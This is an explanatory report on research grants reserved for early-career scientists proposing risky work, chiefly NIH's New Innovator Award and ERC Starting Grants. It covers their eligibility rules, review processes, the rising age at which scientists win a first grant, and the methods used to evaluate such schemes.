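# Funding schemes that reserve high-risk grants for early-career scientists

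## What early-career high-risk grants are and why funders created them

Early-career high-risk grants are research awards for scientists near the start of their independent careers who propose work that may well fail but would be valuable if it succeeded. The two best-known examples both began in 2007. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, runs the New Innovator Award, and the European Research Council (ERC), which supports research in all fields with European Union money, offers Starting Grants. Both fund a principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads the project and is responsible for it. The argument for these awards began as criticism of the most common way of funding research.

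### The ordinary project grant

NIH's standard grant, the R01, is its oldest and most widely used. NIH says in *Research Project (R01)* that the grant supports "a discrete, specified, circumscribed project" within the investigator's interests and competence. An applicant therefore states what she wants to find out, sets out the experiments in order, and argues that she and her university can carry them out. Other scientists review the application and give two marks from 1 to 9, one for the importance of the research and one for its rigor and feasibility. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, they also check that the applicant has sufficient expertise and resources, and they weigh all of this in a single score for overall impact.

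Applicants usually show feasibility with preliminary data, which are results obtained before applying and offered as evidence that the project can work. Middle Tennessee State University's guidance for staff, *NIH R01 General Guidelines* (2025), lists strong preliminary data among the features of a successful R01 proposal. Preliminary data also affect the score for importance, because reviewers assess the rationale for a study against both the current literature and the preliminary data, according to the University of Kentucky's *NIH Simplified Review Framework*. An applicant without preliminary data can therefore score lower on both feasibility and importance.

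Pilot results are better evidence than an argument, and a detailed plan lets reviewers catch a flawed design before funding it. But pilot results are harder for a new PI to produce. An established PI can run the pilot in a laboratory that an earlier grant paid for, while a new PI must first find the staff, equipment and time that the grant was supposed to pay for. Both requirements also make it harder to propose unusual ideas. A scientist who wants to change subjects has no results in the new one, however long her career, and nobody can write an honest five-year plan if the third experiment depends on a surprise in the first.

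NIH first tried to make unusual ideas easier to fund by creating the Pioneer Award in 2004. *Pioneer Comparison Evaluations* reports that biomedical researchers had told NIH that R01 review discouraged risk by requiring detailed experimental plans and proof of feasibility. Many of them also thought that past innovation predicts future achievement and wanted reviewers to weigh it heavily. Favoring past innovation does little for newcomers, who have not had time to build a record of it. NIH added the New Innovator Award three years later. In its call for applications, NIH (2026) says the award is meant to stimulate bold research and support promising people early in their careers, and acknowledges that they may lack the preliminary data needed to do well in traditional review. Preliminary data are optional for this award. The evidence for these problems with traditional review is mostly researchers'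 testimony, and NIH's account of the Pioneer Award's origins does not count the good ideas that R01 review had turned away.

NIH set money aside for newcomers long before it created the New Innovator Award. It dates its first such award to 1977 and that award's successor, the FIRST award, to 1986. Both were small grants, and neither was a high-risk scheme. In 1997 NIH abolished the FIRST award and told newcomers to apply for R01s at whatever level of support their projects needed. The New Innovator Award brought back reserved funding ten years later, but required proposals to be bold.

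Funders had other reasons for creating these grants. In its *Statement of Commitment to New and Early Stage Investigators*, NIH described new investigators as a source of fresh ideas and technologies, and expressed concern about the average age at which scientists first obtain an R01. Budgets were also tight, and in 2008 Jeremy Berg, then director of NIH's institute for general medical sciences, told The Scientist that early-stage investment tends to suffer more when budgets shrink (*High risk NIH grants announced*).

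### Sorting the schemes

It helps to ask whether a funder reserves a scheme's money for early-career applicants and, separately, whether it names risk as an aim. People often conflate the two because the New Innovator Award meets both criteria.

NIH's *Early Stage Investigator (ESI) Policies* defines an Early Stage Investigator as a PI who finished their final research degree or clinical training, whichever came later, within the past ten years and has not yet won a substantial NIH grant for independent research. The category grew out of the New Innovator Award, whose eligibility criteria NIH used in September 2008 as the basis for its general policy for newcomers.

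| Scheme | Money set aside for early-career applicants? | Risk an explicit aim? |
|---|---|---|
| New Innovator Award, DP2 (2007) | Yes | Yes |
| Early Independence Award, DP5 (2011) | Yes | Yes, as part of NIH's high-risk programme |
| Pioneer Award, DP1 (2004) | No, open to all career stages | Yes |
| ERC Starting Grant (2007) | Yes | An objective of the ERC, but not a criterion for selection |
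| Katz R01 | Yes | In part: a new direction, without preliminary data |
| Ordinary first R01 | No, but ESIs get priority | No |

NIH's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* describes the Pioneer Award as open to scientists at all career stages, and NIH's *Investigator Awards* lists it as an award for established investigators. It can be mistaken for an early-career award because it belongs to the same programme as the New Innovator Award, and *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* presents the two side by side in similar language. In the latest Pioneer call, NIH (2026) sets no limit on career stage and requires a direction substantially different from the applicant's current research. That condition makes most sense for someone who already has a research programme to depart from. Good results from Pioneer winners may support the case for flexible funding, but they are weak evidence for giving it to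 early-career scientists.

The Early Independence Award lets a few scientists go straight from a doctorate or clinical training into an independent post, skipping the postdoc, the years of supervised research that normally come between. According to NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the award, reviewers concentrate on the candidate and the host institution and do not require preliminary data. Much of the risk therefore lies in funding someone who has never run a laboratory, whatever the project. NIH cancelled the fiscal 2026 competition because of administrative changes and delays in approvals, according to its *Funding Opportunity* page, and then set a September 2026 deadline for the next one.

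The ERC Starting Grant is harder to classify. It funds researchers who are setting up, or have recently set up, their own research team. In its work programme for 2027, ERC (2026) lists "ground-breaking, high-risk, and ambitious frontier research" among the things it exists to fund. Yet excellence is the sole criterion of evaluation. Panels look mainly at how ground-breaking and ambitious the project is, so they can fund risky work but don't reward risk itself, and applicants must still supply a methodology, a work plan and an assessment of the risks. The term "high-risk grant" fairly describes the ERC's intentions, but whether the panels choose risky work is an empirical question.

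For an ordinary first R01, the answer to both questions is no, though NIH does give early-stage investigators (ESIs) some advantages. It flags their applications and gives priority to those with good scores. It also separates them from established investigators' applications during review, according to its report on support for newcomers in fiscal 2024 and 2025 (NIH, 2026). The Stephen I. Katz award is a hybrid, an R01 for ESIs who are changing direction. It reverses the usual rule, because applications "must not include preliminary data", according to *Stephen I. Katz Early Stage Investigator Research Project Grant*, a page from NIH's institute for diabetes and kidney disease (NIDDK).

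AI alignment, a much younger field, is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend. Some of its funders, many of them philanthropic, make grants directly to individuals, including independent researchers who have no job at a university, company or institute. A career development grant of this kind may pay for study, a change of field or a few months of exploratory work. NIH and the ERC, by contrast, make their awards through a host institution, and a New Innovator must hold an independent research post there. Both kinds of funder back people with short records and uncertain ideas, but a grant that supports one person while she tries out a problem is a much smaller commitment than one that supports a laboratory, and it can fail in different ways.

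### Three meanings of "high-risk"

Funders and the scholars who study them use "high-risk" in at least three senses. A project may be likely to miss its aim, it may be unusual in its method or in the ideas it combines, or its possible payoffs may range from nothing to a great deal. These traits often occur together, but not always. For example, an attempt to develop a drug for a target where several companies have failed can use standard methods and still be likely to fail. Borrowing a reliable technique from a distant field may be unusual but fairly safe.

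The case for high-risk grants depends on the chance of a very valuable result, since a high chance of failure is not by itself a reason to fund a project. Suppose one project is certain to produce 10 units of value, and another has a one-in-ten chance of producing 100 and otherwise produces nothing. Both are worth 10 on average, but the standard deviation, which measures the spread of outcomes, is 0 for the first and 30 for the second. If success in the second project produced only 10 units, it would still fail nine times in ten, but its average value would fall to 1 and its standard deviation to 3.

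Each meaning requires different evidence. To observe failure, an evaluator needs a record of what the PI set out to do and a judgement, usually from experts, on whether she did it. Publication counts are a poor substitute because a project can miss its aim and still produce a respectable number of papers. NIH also gives New Innovator and Pioneer winners unusual freedom to change direction, so it is unclear whether a PI who drops the original idea in year two and succeeds with another has failed.

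Unusualness is easier to observe, which is one reason so many studies rely on it. Experts can rate it, or researchers can calculate a novelty measure, which scores how unusual a paper's combination of earlier sources is. A typical measure gives a high score to papers whose reference lists pair journals that have rarely appeared together before. It covers only published work, so it misses projects that failed completely. A study that finds more novelty among grant winners may therefore provide no evidence about how often their projects failed.

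The spread of results shows up in their distribution across many grants, for instance in the share of papers that become very highly cited and the share that almost nobody cites, but not in an average. It is harder to measure in small schemes. For fiscal 2027, NIH expects to make about 30 New Innovator awards and about 7 Pioneer awards. If each project had an independent one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough (an invented figure, for illustration), there would be about a 4 per cent chance that a year's New Innovator awards produced no breakthroughs, and about a 48 per cent chance for the Pioneer awards. An evaluator could therefore learn very little about a scheme of that size from a single year's results, good or bad.

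### How researchers estimate a grant's effect

Evaluating these grants requires a fair comparison as well as the right measure. Panels choose people who already look promising, so winners would probably do better than other scientists even if the grant did nothing for them. Researchers have three main ways to deal with this.

A matched comparison pairs grant winners with similar people who did not receive the grant, based on factors such as field, career age and earlier publications. NIH commissioned a comparison of roughly this kind for the Pioneer Award. It used publication statistics and expert ratings to compare winners' research with work funded by R01s and by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder. Rejected applicants are another possible comparison group, with the advantage that they wanted the same grant. CORDIS's *The impacts of the ERC Starting Grants programme* describes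 an EU-funded project that used them to study Starting Grants. A matched comparison can show whether winners did better than people with similar records, but it cannot rule out that the panel saw something those records leave out, such as a better idea or a more impressive interview.

A regression discontinuity design compares applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally good, because small accidents of scoring decide who gets funded. If their later careers differ sharply, the grant is the likely cause. The ERC funds recommended proposals in rank order until the money runs out, which creates the kind of line this method needs. About 370 Starting Grants are expected from the 2027 call, which should leave a fair number of applicants close to the line. Seven Pioneer awards would not supply enough. The result applies only to applicants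 near the line, and the effect on the candidates a panel ranks highest could be larger or smaller.

Difference-in-differences compares changes over time:

effect = (winners after − winners before) − (non-winners after − non-winners before)

If winners go from 4 papers a year to 7 and non-winners from 3 to 5, the estimate is one extra paper a year. Subtracting the earlier figures removes any fixed gap between the groups, such as a lasting difference in talent. The method measures the grant's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grant. That is a demanding assumption for early-career scientists, because they have few earlier years to compare and a panel looking for promise may pick those whose work was already improving fastest.

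What "the effect of the grant" means also depends on the comparison group. A regression discontinuity compares winners with near misses, who may have gone without comparable money, so it mostly estimates the effect of winning the grant compared with losing it. To learn whether a high-risk award produces bolder science than an ordinary grant of similar size, a researcher has to compare its winners with winners of the ordinary grant. Researchers usually do this with a matched comparison, which protects less well against selection bias.

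## The age at which scientists win their first major grant

NIH reserved money for newcomers partly because of the age at which scientists first obtain an R01. Researchers can measure that age from birth dates and award records, without a comparison group. It rose for more than thirty years and has changed little since the late 2000s. Whether special awards can lower it depends on why it rose and how many scientists receive them.

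### The rise and the plateau

In October 2026, NIH (2026) announced that the average age of scientists leading their first R01-equivalent grant had risen from 38 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 2025. R01-equivalent grants include the R01 and other substantial independent awards, such as the New Innovator and Pioneer awards. According to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21*, 42 was the median in 2025, while the mean was 43.1, because a few people win their first grant late in their careers. NIH did not specify whether the 38 was a median or a mean. It was probably a median, since NIH compared it with one, in which case the typical first-time recipient became four years older in thirty years. If it was a mean, the mean rose by about five years.

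Older figures, which are all means, extend the trend further back. According to NIH data in *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*, the average age at which scientists with PhDs won their first NIH grant rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. For physicians it rose from 36.7 to 43.3 over the same years. *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* (Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues, 2011) puts the average for all new investigators at 36 in 1980 and 42 in 2008. The average did not rise nearly as far as some projections from that time, which put it at 48 or even 54 by 2016. Since 2021 the median has been 42 or 43 every year, and the mean has stayed between 43.1 and 43.9.

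The plateau is slightly less flat than it looks, because NIH now counts more kinds of grant as R01-equivalents. NIH's *Average Age of Principal Investigators* (2008) gives a mean of 42.6 for fiscal 2007, counting only the R01 and three closely related grants. The current list adds the New Innovator, Pioneer and Early Independence awards and the R35, which supports an investigator's research as a whole instead of a single project. Most of these go to younger people. Only the R01 and the R37 appear on both lists and still have first-time winners. Counting just those two gives a mean of about 44.0 for 2025, which would be a rise of 1.4 years since 2007, compared with half a year using the current list. This count overstates the rise, because many scientists who now start on an R35 would once have started on an R01. The comparable rise is probably between half a year and 1.4 years.

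Matthews and colleagues examined whether the late start matters for discovery by looking at 96 scientists who won Nobel prizes between 1980 and 2010 for work related to biomedicine. The laureates had done that work at an average age of 41, a year younger than the average new NIH investigator. This is weak evidence that a late start hinders discovery, because scientists can make important discoveries before they hold an R01, in someone else's laboratory or on other money, and laureates are too unusual to represent other scientists. The loss of time is clearer, since a scientist who gets her first major grant at 42 instead of 36 has six fewer years of substantial funding for problems of her own choosing.

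Comparable European figures are scarce. Jeang (2007), in *The young, not-so-young, and the 2007 Retrovirology Prize*, put the average age at which German scientists received their first independent grant at 41, close to the American figure at the time. That figure is second-hand and almost twenty years old, and a single figure for one country cannot show a trend. The ERC bases eligibility for Starting Grants on years since the PhD, so its rules don't directly indicate recipients' ages either.

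### Which grants newcomers win first

The overall median conceals large differences between awards. The figures below cover people who won their first R01-equivalent grant in fiscal 2025.

| First major award | First-time awardees | Mean age | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| R01 | 1,230 | 44.1 | 43 |
| R35 | 299 | 40.1 | 39 |
| New Innovator Award, DP2 | 41 | 37.4 | 37 |
| Early Independence Award, DP5 | 12 | 34.0 | 34 |
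| DP1 (the Pioneer Award's code) | 8 | 38.1 | 37 |
| All, including 145 on other grants | 1,735 | 43.1 | 42 |

The DP1 (Pioneer Award) row covers only the eight people whose first major grant was a DP1. It excludes winners who already had a major grant, so its median does not show the age of Pioneer winners in general. With so few people in the row, the median has varied between 36 and 40 since 2021. NIH groups the DP1 with awards "generally targeted to researchers earlier in their career", although the Pioneer Award has no such target.

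Eligibility rules account for much of the age gap between the New Innovator Award and the R01, because only early-stage investigators (ESIs) can win the former, while anyone can win a first R01. According to NIH, the median age in 2025 was 40 for ESIs who won an R01-equivalent grant and 47 for first-time winners past the ten-year limit on ESI status. The fairer comparison is therefore between the New Innovator figure of 37 and the ESI figure of 40. The three-year difference might arise because preliminary data are optional for the New Innovator Award, which lets people apply sooner, or because reviewers prefer applicants who have moved fast. Age data alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

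In 2025 the median age at a first award was 41 for PhDs, 43 for physicians and 45 for people with both degrees. The gap between physicians and PhDs has been fairly stable, and NIH suggests that clinical training may explain it. PhDs made up about 70 per cent of first-time awardees, so their ages largely determine the overall median.

How far does the New Innovator Award pull down the overall age? Its 41 winners were 2.4 per cent of the 1,735 first-time awardees. Without them, the mean age would have been:

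(1,735 × 43.1 − 41 × 37.4) ÷ 1,694 ≈ 43.24

The difference is about 0.14 years, or seven weeks. This is a high estimate, because it assumes that none of the 41 would otherwise have won another grant. If all of them had instead won an R01 two years later, the award would have lowered the mean by less than three weeks. The scheme was larger in 2022, when 90 of 2,526 first-time awardees were New Innovators, but leaving them out would still have raised the mean by only about 0.22 years. To lower today's mean by a full year, NIH would need about 340 New Innovators among the same number of first-time awardees, roughly eight times as many as it had.

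### Why the age rose

The most detailed evidence comes from the National Cancer Institute (NCI), NIH's largest institute. Antman, Gorelik and colleagues at the NCI (2021) used NIH's internal records to follow everyone who applied for or held an NCI R01 or its equivalent between 1990 and 2016. Among PhDs, the mean age at the first award rose from 36.2 to 44.9 and the median from 36 to 43. They were hardly any older when they finished the PhD, but the median wait from then until the first award doubled from 6 years to 12.

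About two-thirds of the added time passed before these scientists submitted a first R01 application, so reviewers' decisions can directly account for at most the remaining third. NCI had no data on how the scientists spent the earlier years, but they may have spent them in postdoctoral training, looking for a post and setting up a laboratory. Medical schools were also hiring professors later. The average age of new appointees rose from 34–36 in 1980 to 37.5–40 in 2004, depending on their degree, according to *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*.

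Some of this "longer training" may be time spent waiting for a post. The Good Science Project's *Bringing Greater Balance to the Force (the Biomedical Scientific Workforce, that is)* (2022) compares about 8,100 new US biomedical doctorates in 2021 with the 1,412 early-stage investigators who won a first R01-equivalent grant in 2020. Not every PhD wants to run a laboratory, so the essay's implied success rate of 17 per cent should not be taken literally. But if many more people want posts than there are posts, candidates will stay in postdocs until one opens, whether or not they need more training.

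Older scientists staying in their jobs may have lengthened the wait for a first grant. Until 1994, US universities could require professors to retire at a fixed age. Antman and colleagues found that the number of NCI grant holders aged 65 or over grew about sixfold after that year, but they were still only 10 per cent of the total in 2016. Over the whole period, the share aged 44 or under fell from 47 to 21 per cent. The end of mandatory retirement helps to explain why grant holders as a group became older. It affects the age at first grant less directly, through the number of vacancies, and the timing only partly fits. The age at first award began to level off in the early 2000s, while the share of older grant holders kept rising for at least another decade. If the end of mandatory retirement had been the main cause, the age at first award should have kept rising too.

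When Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, the scientists who gained most at NCI were aged 45 to 64. They already had laboratories and could apply at once, whereas universities take years to create and fill a new post. Newcomers fared worse after the doubling ended. Berg (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, shows that the share of project grant applications that won funding fell from over 30 per cent to 20 per cent or less within a couple of years, as applications surged and the budget flattened.

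The remaining possible cause is peer review. In a 2017 study reported by Inside Higher Ed, Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and his brother Jonathan argued that NIH's system was biased by age. They compared the number of R01 holders in each age group with the number of basic-science faculty who could have held one. Between 1982 and 2014, this ratio fell for scientists under 46 and rose for those over 55. The brothers ruled out a shortage of money because NIH's budget almost tripled after inflation over that period. They also found that since 1995, annual R01 funding had grown by $2.3 billion for scientists over 55 and shrunk by $6.5 million for younger grantees.

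Their ratio depends on both how many scientists apply and what share of applicants succeed, so it can fall even if reviewers treat young applicants exactly as before. Suppose 50 of 100 young faculty apply and a fifth of them win, which makes 10 grant holders. If only 30 of 100 apply a decade later and a fifth still win, there are 6 grant holders, and the ratio has fallen by 40 per cent.

Antman and colleagues examined funding rates and application numbers separately. They found no statistically significant difference in funding rates across nine age groups in 1990, 2000, 2010 or 2016. The result for 2000 is the most informative because NIH had by then abolished the FIRST award for newcomers and had not yet adopted its policy of favoring early-stage investigators. But applications from scientists aged 60 to 64 rose sevenfold between 1990 and 2016, while those from 35- to 39-year-olds stayed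 flat and those from scientists under 35 fell by about two-thirds. Charette, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Shifting Demographics among Research Project Grant Awardees*, also found roughly equal award rates at all ages across NIH between 1998 and 2014. Even Michael Levitt, speaking to The Scientist, named two causes other than bias, the general aging of scientists and the sudden jump in NIH's budget.

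Charette and colleagues, most of them at NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, proposed a mechanism by which the population of funded scientists could age without any prejudice in review. Older investigators hold more grants each, and many US biomedical researchers depend on grants for their salaries. If 60 per cent of renewal applications fail, a scientist with one grant up for renewal has a 60 per cent chance of losing all her NIH funding. A colleague with two up for renewal has a 36 per cent chance, if the decisions are independent. Over many years, the scientists who remain funded would be older on average, even if every application had the same odds. Charette and colleagues inferred this from average numbers of grants and did not follow individuals. The mechanism also explains who stays in the system better than it explains when people enter it.

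Peer review may still put young scientists at a disadvantage, even if they are funded at the same rate as older ones. If only the strongest young scientists apply, they should be funded at a higher rate than average, so an equal rate would hide a disadvantage. A new PI who believes that reviewers want preliminary data may also spend two years collecting them before she applies, and that delay would appear in NCI's figures as time before the first application. So the evidence counts against the idea that reviewers simply prefer older applicants, but it is compatible with the complaint that led NIH to create its high-risk awards.

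### The 2008 policy and what followed

NIH's general response to the rising age was to adopt two rules in 2008, which its *Next Generation Researchers Initiative Working Group Report* (2018) describes. The first required institutes to fund new investigators, meaning anyone without a previous major NIH grant, at success rates comparable to those of established investigators applying for new grants. The second required at least half of the new investigators they funded to be early-stage investigators (ESIs). NIH also grouped newcomers' applications in peer review, and told reviewers to expect less preliminary information from them and to give more weight to the proposed approach than to past research.

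By NCI's own figures, the wait for a first R01 began to stabilize in 2005, three years before NIH adopted the policy. Charette and colleagues found that the share of grant holders aged 40 or under stopped falling after 2006. The policy therefore did not start the plateau, although Antman and colleagues credit it with apparently stopping any further increase in the wait, and the Levitts also thought it was working. It may have kept the age from rising again in the years of tight funding that followed.

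It also reached fewer newcomers than it would have a decade earlier. Of the PhDs who won their first NCI grant between 1996 and 2002, 65 per cent did so within ten years of the degree, compared with 46 per cent of those who won one between 2010 and 2016. Antman and colleagues suggested extending the limit to 12 or 13 years, but conceded that this might raise the age at first award. Helping people who have waited longest conflicts with lowering the average age of winners.

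The newcomers' gains came at other scientists' expense. Charette and colleagues found that after 2006 the losses shifted to those aged 41 to 55, who lacked both the protection of the new rules and the multiple grants that older scientists held. Keeping funding had also become harder. According to NIH, over 55 per cent of scientists who won their first R01-equivalent grant in 1996 won another substantial award within five years, compared with 38 per cent of those who won their first in 2011.

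NIH changed its plans three times in 2017. In May it proposed capping each investigator's support at the equivalent of three R01s, which would have freed money for others, but senior scientists objected. In August it said it would prioritize a new category, "early established" investigators, alongside ESIs. By December it had shifted priority to scientists at risk of losing all their funding, whatever their age. "Age should not matter," said its deputy director, Larry Tabak, according to The Scientist's *NIH Revises Funding Strategy for Young Researchers*. NIH's advisers supported the December change in 2018, after a trial analysis showed that prioritizing "early established" investigators would rescue them at the expense of very similar scientists who narrowly missed the definition.

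The same advisers considered a proposal to make more use of the New Innovator Award, so that young scientists could move on from their postdoctoral topics. They agreed with the goal but preferred to pursue it through other grants, such as an R01 that required no preliminary data. The Katz R01 now fits that description.

### The fall of 2025 and the record of 2026

NIH figures show that for several years early-stage investigators had a funding rate almost as high as that of established investigators, but then both groups' rates fell steeply. The funding rate here is the share of applicants, not applications, that won at least one new R01-equivalent grant in the year.

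| Fiscal year | ESI applicants | ESI awardees | ESI funding rate | Established investigators' funding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,410 | 1,513 | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| 2022 | 5,435 | 1,609 | 29.6% | 32.6% |
| 2023 | 5,325 | 1,587 | 29.8% | 31.9% |
| 2024 | 5,446 | 1,423 | 26.1% | 27.3% |
| 2025 | 6,065 | 1,144 | 18.9% | 19.6% |

The funding rate fell mostly because there were fewer awards. If the number of ESI applicants had stayed at its 2023 level, 1,144 awards would have meant a funding rate of 21.5 per cent, so the growth in applicants accounts for about a quarter of the fall.

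According to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers*, the number of new and renewed R01-equivalent awards fell by 22 per cent in 2025, even though total spending on R01-equivalent grants rose by 4 per cent. A change in how NIH pays for grants probably explains part of the fall. NIH has usually funded a grant one year at a time, out of successive budgets. In June 2025 it began to require that half of the money remaining for new and renewed project grants go to awards that it pays for in full at the start.

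Suppose that NIH has $30 million for new five-year grants that each cost $600,000 a year. If it pays for them annually, it can start 50. If it spends half the money on grants paid in full at the start, at $3 million each, it can start 5 of those and 25 paid annually, or 30 in total. The prepaid grants need no more money in later years, so the shortage should ease with time, but that won't help researchers whose ESI status runs out before then. The rule cannot explain the whole decline, because the ESI funding rate had already fallen by nearly four percentage points in 2024.

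The ESI policy somewhat protected newcomers, but only those within the ten-year limit. The funding rate for new investigators past the limit fell from 18.0 per cent in 2023 to 10.0 per cent in 2025, a steeper proportional drop than that of either group in the table. Between 2024 and 2025, NIH funded 20 per cent fewer ESIs and cut awards to the older newcomers by a third. Because the older group shrank more, the mean age at first award fell from 43.9 to 43.1, so a lower age at first grant is not, by itself, evidence that young scientists are having an easier time.

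In fiscal 2026 the number of ESI awardees rose to 1,648, the highest that NIH has recorded. This is 25 per cent more than the ten-year average of 1,323 that NIH used for comparison and 44 per cent more than in 2025, but only 2 per cent more than in 2022. An applicant's chances also depend on how many others applied. If the number of ESI applicants was the same as in 2025, the funding rate would be about 27 per cent. If it grew by another 11 per cent, as it did in 2025, the rate would be about 24 per cent. Either rate would be lower than in 2023, despite the record number of awards.

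## Who may apply and how risky proposals are judged

The ten-year limit that defined protected newcomers in 2025 also determines who can compete for a New Innovator Award. The ERC has a similar limit, which it recently relaxed. Both funders count years since the end of training rather than age, so they reserve money for people with short research careers, who are not always young.

### The eligibility clocks

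NIH requires New Innovator applicants to be early-stage investigators (ESIs) on the day they apply. In its latest call, NIH says it may extend the ten-year eligibility period for childbirth, family care, illness, disability or a natural disaster, among other reasons. A decision on an extension can take several weeks, and NIH may not review an application if its records do not show the applicant as an ESI.

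The bar on earlier NIH grants applies until the new award begins. A scientist may have an R01 application under review at the same time, as long as the two projects do not overlap, but if the R01 is awarded first, she can no longer accept the New Innovator Award. The rule spreads money among more people, but a scientist who proposes one conventional project and one bold one can lose the money for the bold one because the conventional one was funded first.

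Applicants must also hold an independent research post at a US institution by September 2027, meaning one that automatically entitles them to apply for R01s. Postdocs can apply only if an institution promises them such a post in writing. This requirement may exclude more people than the ten-year limit does, because the ten years include time spent as a postdoc.

The Early Independence Award has a much shorter eligibility window, from roughly a year before to a year after finishing the doctorate or clinical training, so someone three years into a postdoc cannot apply.

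For the ERC's 2026 call, Starting Grant applicants had to have defended their PhD between two and seven years before 1 January 2026, according to CORDIS's *HORIZON ERC 2026 STG*. For 2027, the ERC dropped the two-year wait and raised the upper limit to ten years, according to the University of Zurich's *ERC WP 2027 Changes to eligibility rules*. Applicants can still get extra time for documented reasons such as parental leave or clinical training. In a notice reproduced in the University of Macedonia's *ERC Work Programme*, the ERC says it widened the window because academic careers today are varied.

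The ERC also moved the window for its mid-career Consolidator Grants to 5–15 years after the PhD, so for five years a scientist can choose between the two schemes. In Times Higher Education's *Scholars eligible for grants straight after PhD under ERC rules*, Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, defended the overlap as necessary for flexibility. But the new rules put new graduates in the same competition as people with ten years of results. If panels give much weight to past work, new graduates will have little chance of winning.

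### One scientist, several clocks

Suppose Ana finished her PhD in June 2018 at 29. She spent seven years as a postdoc, had a child in 2021, and started her own laboratory at a US university in 2025. By August 2026 she is 37.

She stopped being eligible for an Early Independence Award around mid-2019, during her first postdoc. If she had wanted to move to Europe, she would have been about half a year past the limit for the ERC's 2026 call, unless she could document enough leave. The 2027 rules make her eligible again, because she will be eight and a half years past her PhD on the date the ERC uses. If the rules stay the same, she can also apply in 2028, but not in 2029.

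At NIH she remains an ESI until June 2028. If the New Innovator deadline stays in August, she can apply in 2026 and 2027, and a one-year extension for the birth of her child would give her a third attempt. Each attempt is slow, since the current competition closed in August 2026 and its winners can start no earlier than July 2027. If she wins an R01 in the meantime, she immediately becomes ineligible for the New Innovator competition, however much of her ESI period remains.

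Ben worked in industry for eight years before his doctorate. He is 45, but he meets the same time limits as Ana because they finished their PhDs on the same day. Chloe is 36, the youngest of the three, but she finished her PhD in June 2015, at 25, and is too late for both awards without an extension. Limits based on career age are fairer to people who came to research late, but they disadvantage those who qualified early and then waited for a post.

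Clinical training widens the difference between the NIH and ERC eligibility periods. If a physician completed a PhD in 2015 and clinical training in 2021, NIH counts its ten-year eligibility period from 2021. The ERC counts from the PhD and adds time for training, so the physician must document the grounds for an extension.

### From essay to award at NIH

A New Innovator applicant submits an essay of up to ten pages, a biographical sketch, a list of current funding and a short statement about facilities. In the essay she explains why the problem matters, what makes her approach unusual, what in her past work shows creativity, and why an ordinary grant would not suit the project. NIH does not accept letters of support. It tells her to leave out a detailed experimental plan, but she must say what she will do if her approach fails.

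First, reviewers chosen to match the scientific areas the applicant has named assess the application by mail. A second group, with broader expertise, then sees the results and chooses which applications to discuss and score. There is no interview. The second group can still select an application the first reviewers disagreed about, although the rules don't require it to.

Both groups use the same criteria, scoring the importance of the problem, the investigator, the innovation, the approach and the research environment separately before giving an overall score. NIH asks them to emphasize importance, novelty and the applicant's creative potential. But the questions about approach include whether the strategy will establish feasibility and whether the applicant has set benchmarks for success. A reviewer who wants the reassurance of a conventional proposal can therefore still mark down an application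 that doesn't provide it.

After peer review, recommended applications go to the Council of Councils, an NIH-wide advisory body. NIH then decides which to fund. It considers scientific merit, available money, the balance of subjects, whether the science is unusually cross-cutting, and the applicant's potential to lead groundbreaking work "despite inherent risks". This gives it some freedom to depart from the order of the scores.

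The Pioneer Award puts more weight on the person. Applicants write an essay without a detailed plan, since NIH expects the plan to change, and must show that the project is a real departure from their current research. Three referees send confidential letters about the applicant's creativity. A single panel generally discusses the top half of the applications, and a panel of outside experts then interviews the strongest candidates. An advisory council reviews the recommended applications before NIH decides.

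An interview lets candidates answer objections that might otherwise lead to rejection, though it may also reward confident speakers. Referees can supply evidence that a publication list leaves out, but requiring references helps applicants who already know influential scientists, and newcomers are less likely to know any.

In 2008, 440 people applied for NIH's Pioneer Award and 16 won, a success rate of 3.6 per cent. NIH's calls for fiscal 2027 do not give the number of applicants, so a current rate cannot be calculated from them.

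### The ERC's two rounds

ERC panels judge Starting Grants in two rounds. In the first, panel members read the applicant's record and a short synopsis of the project. In the second, the panel and outside specialists read the full proposals of the applicants who passed, and the panel interviews those applicants. The panel then ranks the proposals it recommends for funding.

Applications have grown so fast that most applicants now have very little chance of funding. *EU Starting Grants reshape research with €705m for early-career scientists*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the 2026 call drew 4,807 proposals and the ERC funded 421, or 8.8 per cent. The 2027 call drew 7,710, and the planned budget would pay for about 373 grants, or 4.8 per cent, according to *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, in ERR News. The ERC could still increase that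 budget. If it funded 421 proposals again, the success rate would be 5.5 per cent, so the growth in applications accounts for more than four-fifths of the expected fall.

The wider eligibility window probably explains much of the increase, since it doubled the number of PhD cohorts that could apply. But applications had already grown by 13 and 22 per cent in the two previous calls, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. Mari Moora, vice-rector for research at the University of Tartu and a former panel member, attributes much of the latest rise to proposals written with AI. She told ERR News that a good, original idea has roughly the same chance as before, because many of the additional proposals are poor. If she is right, strong applicants face less competition than the headline success rate suggests. However, her evidence is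 her own impression that the text is dull and unoriginal, which could also be true of proposals written without AI.

Reviewers also have less time for each proposal when more are submitted. *Il rischio di esclusione dall'accesso ai finanziamenti europei ERC*, an article in the University of Padua's magazine Il Bo Live, reports that panels used to assess 50 to 150 proposals and recently had as many as 250. The ERC has 28 panels, so the 2027 call averages about 275 proposals per panel. A hurried first reading is likely to put ideas that take time to understand at the greatest disadvantage.

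The ERC tried to reduce the load by limiting repeat applications. Under its existing rules, a B in the first round generally bars an applicant from the next annual call, and a C from the next two. In April 2026 Leptin announced plans for tighter limits, and the European Research Council's *Applying for an ERC grant in the 2027 competitions* presented them as part of the new rules. After researchers objected, the ERC kept the existing restrictions for Starting Grants, according to ERR News. It still adopted a rule that nobody may hold a Starting Grant twice, and it allows one submission per applicant under the 2027 work programme.

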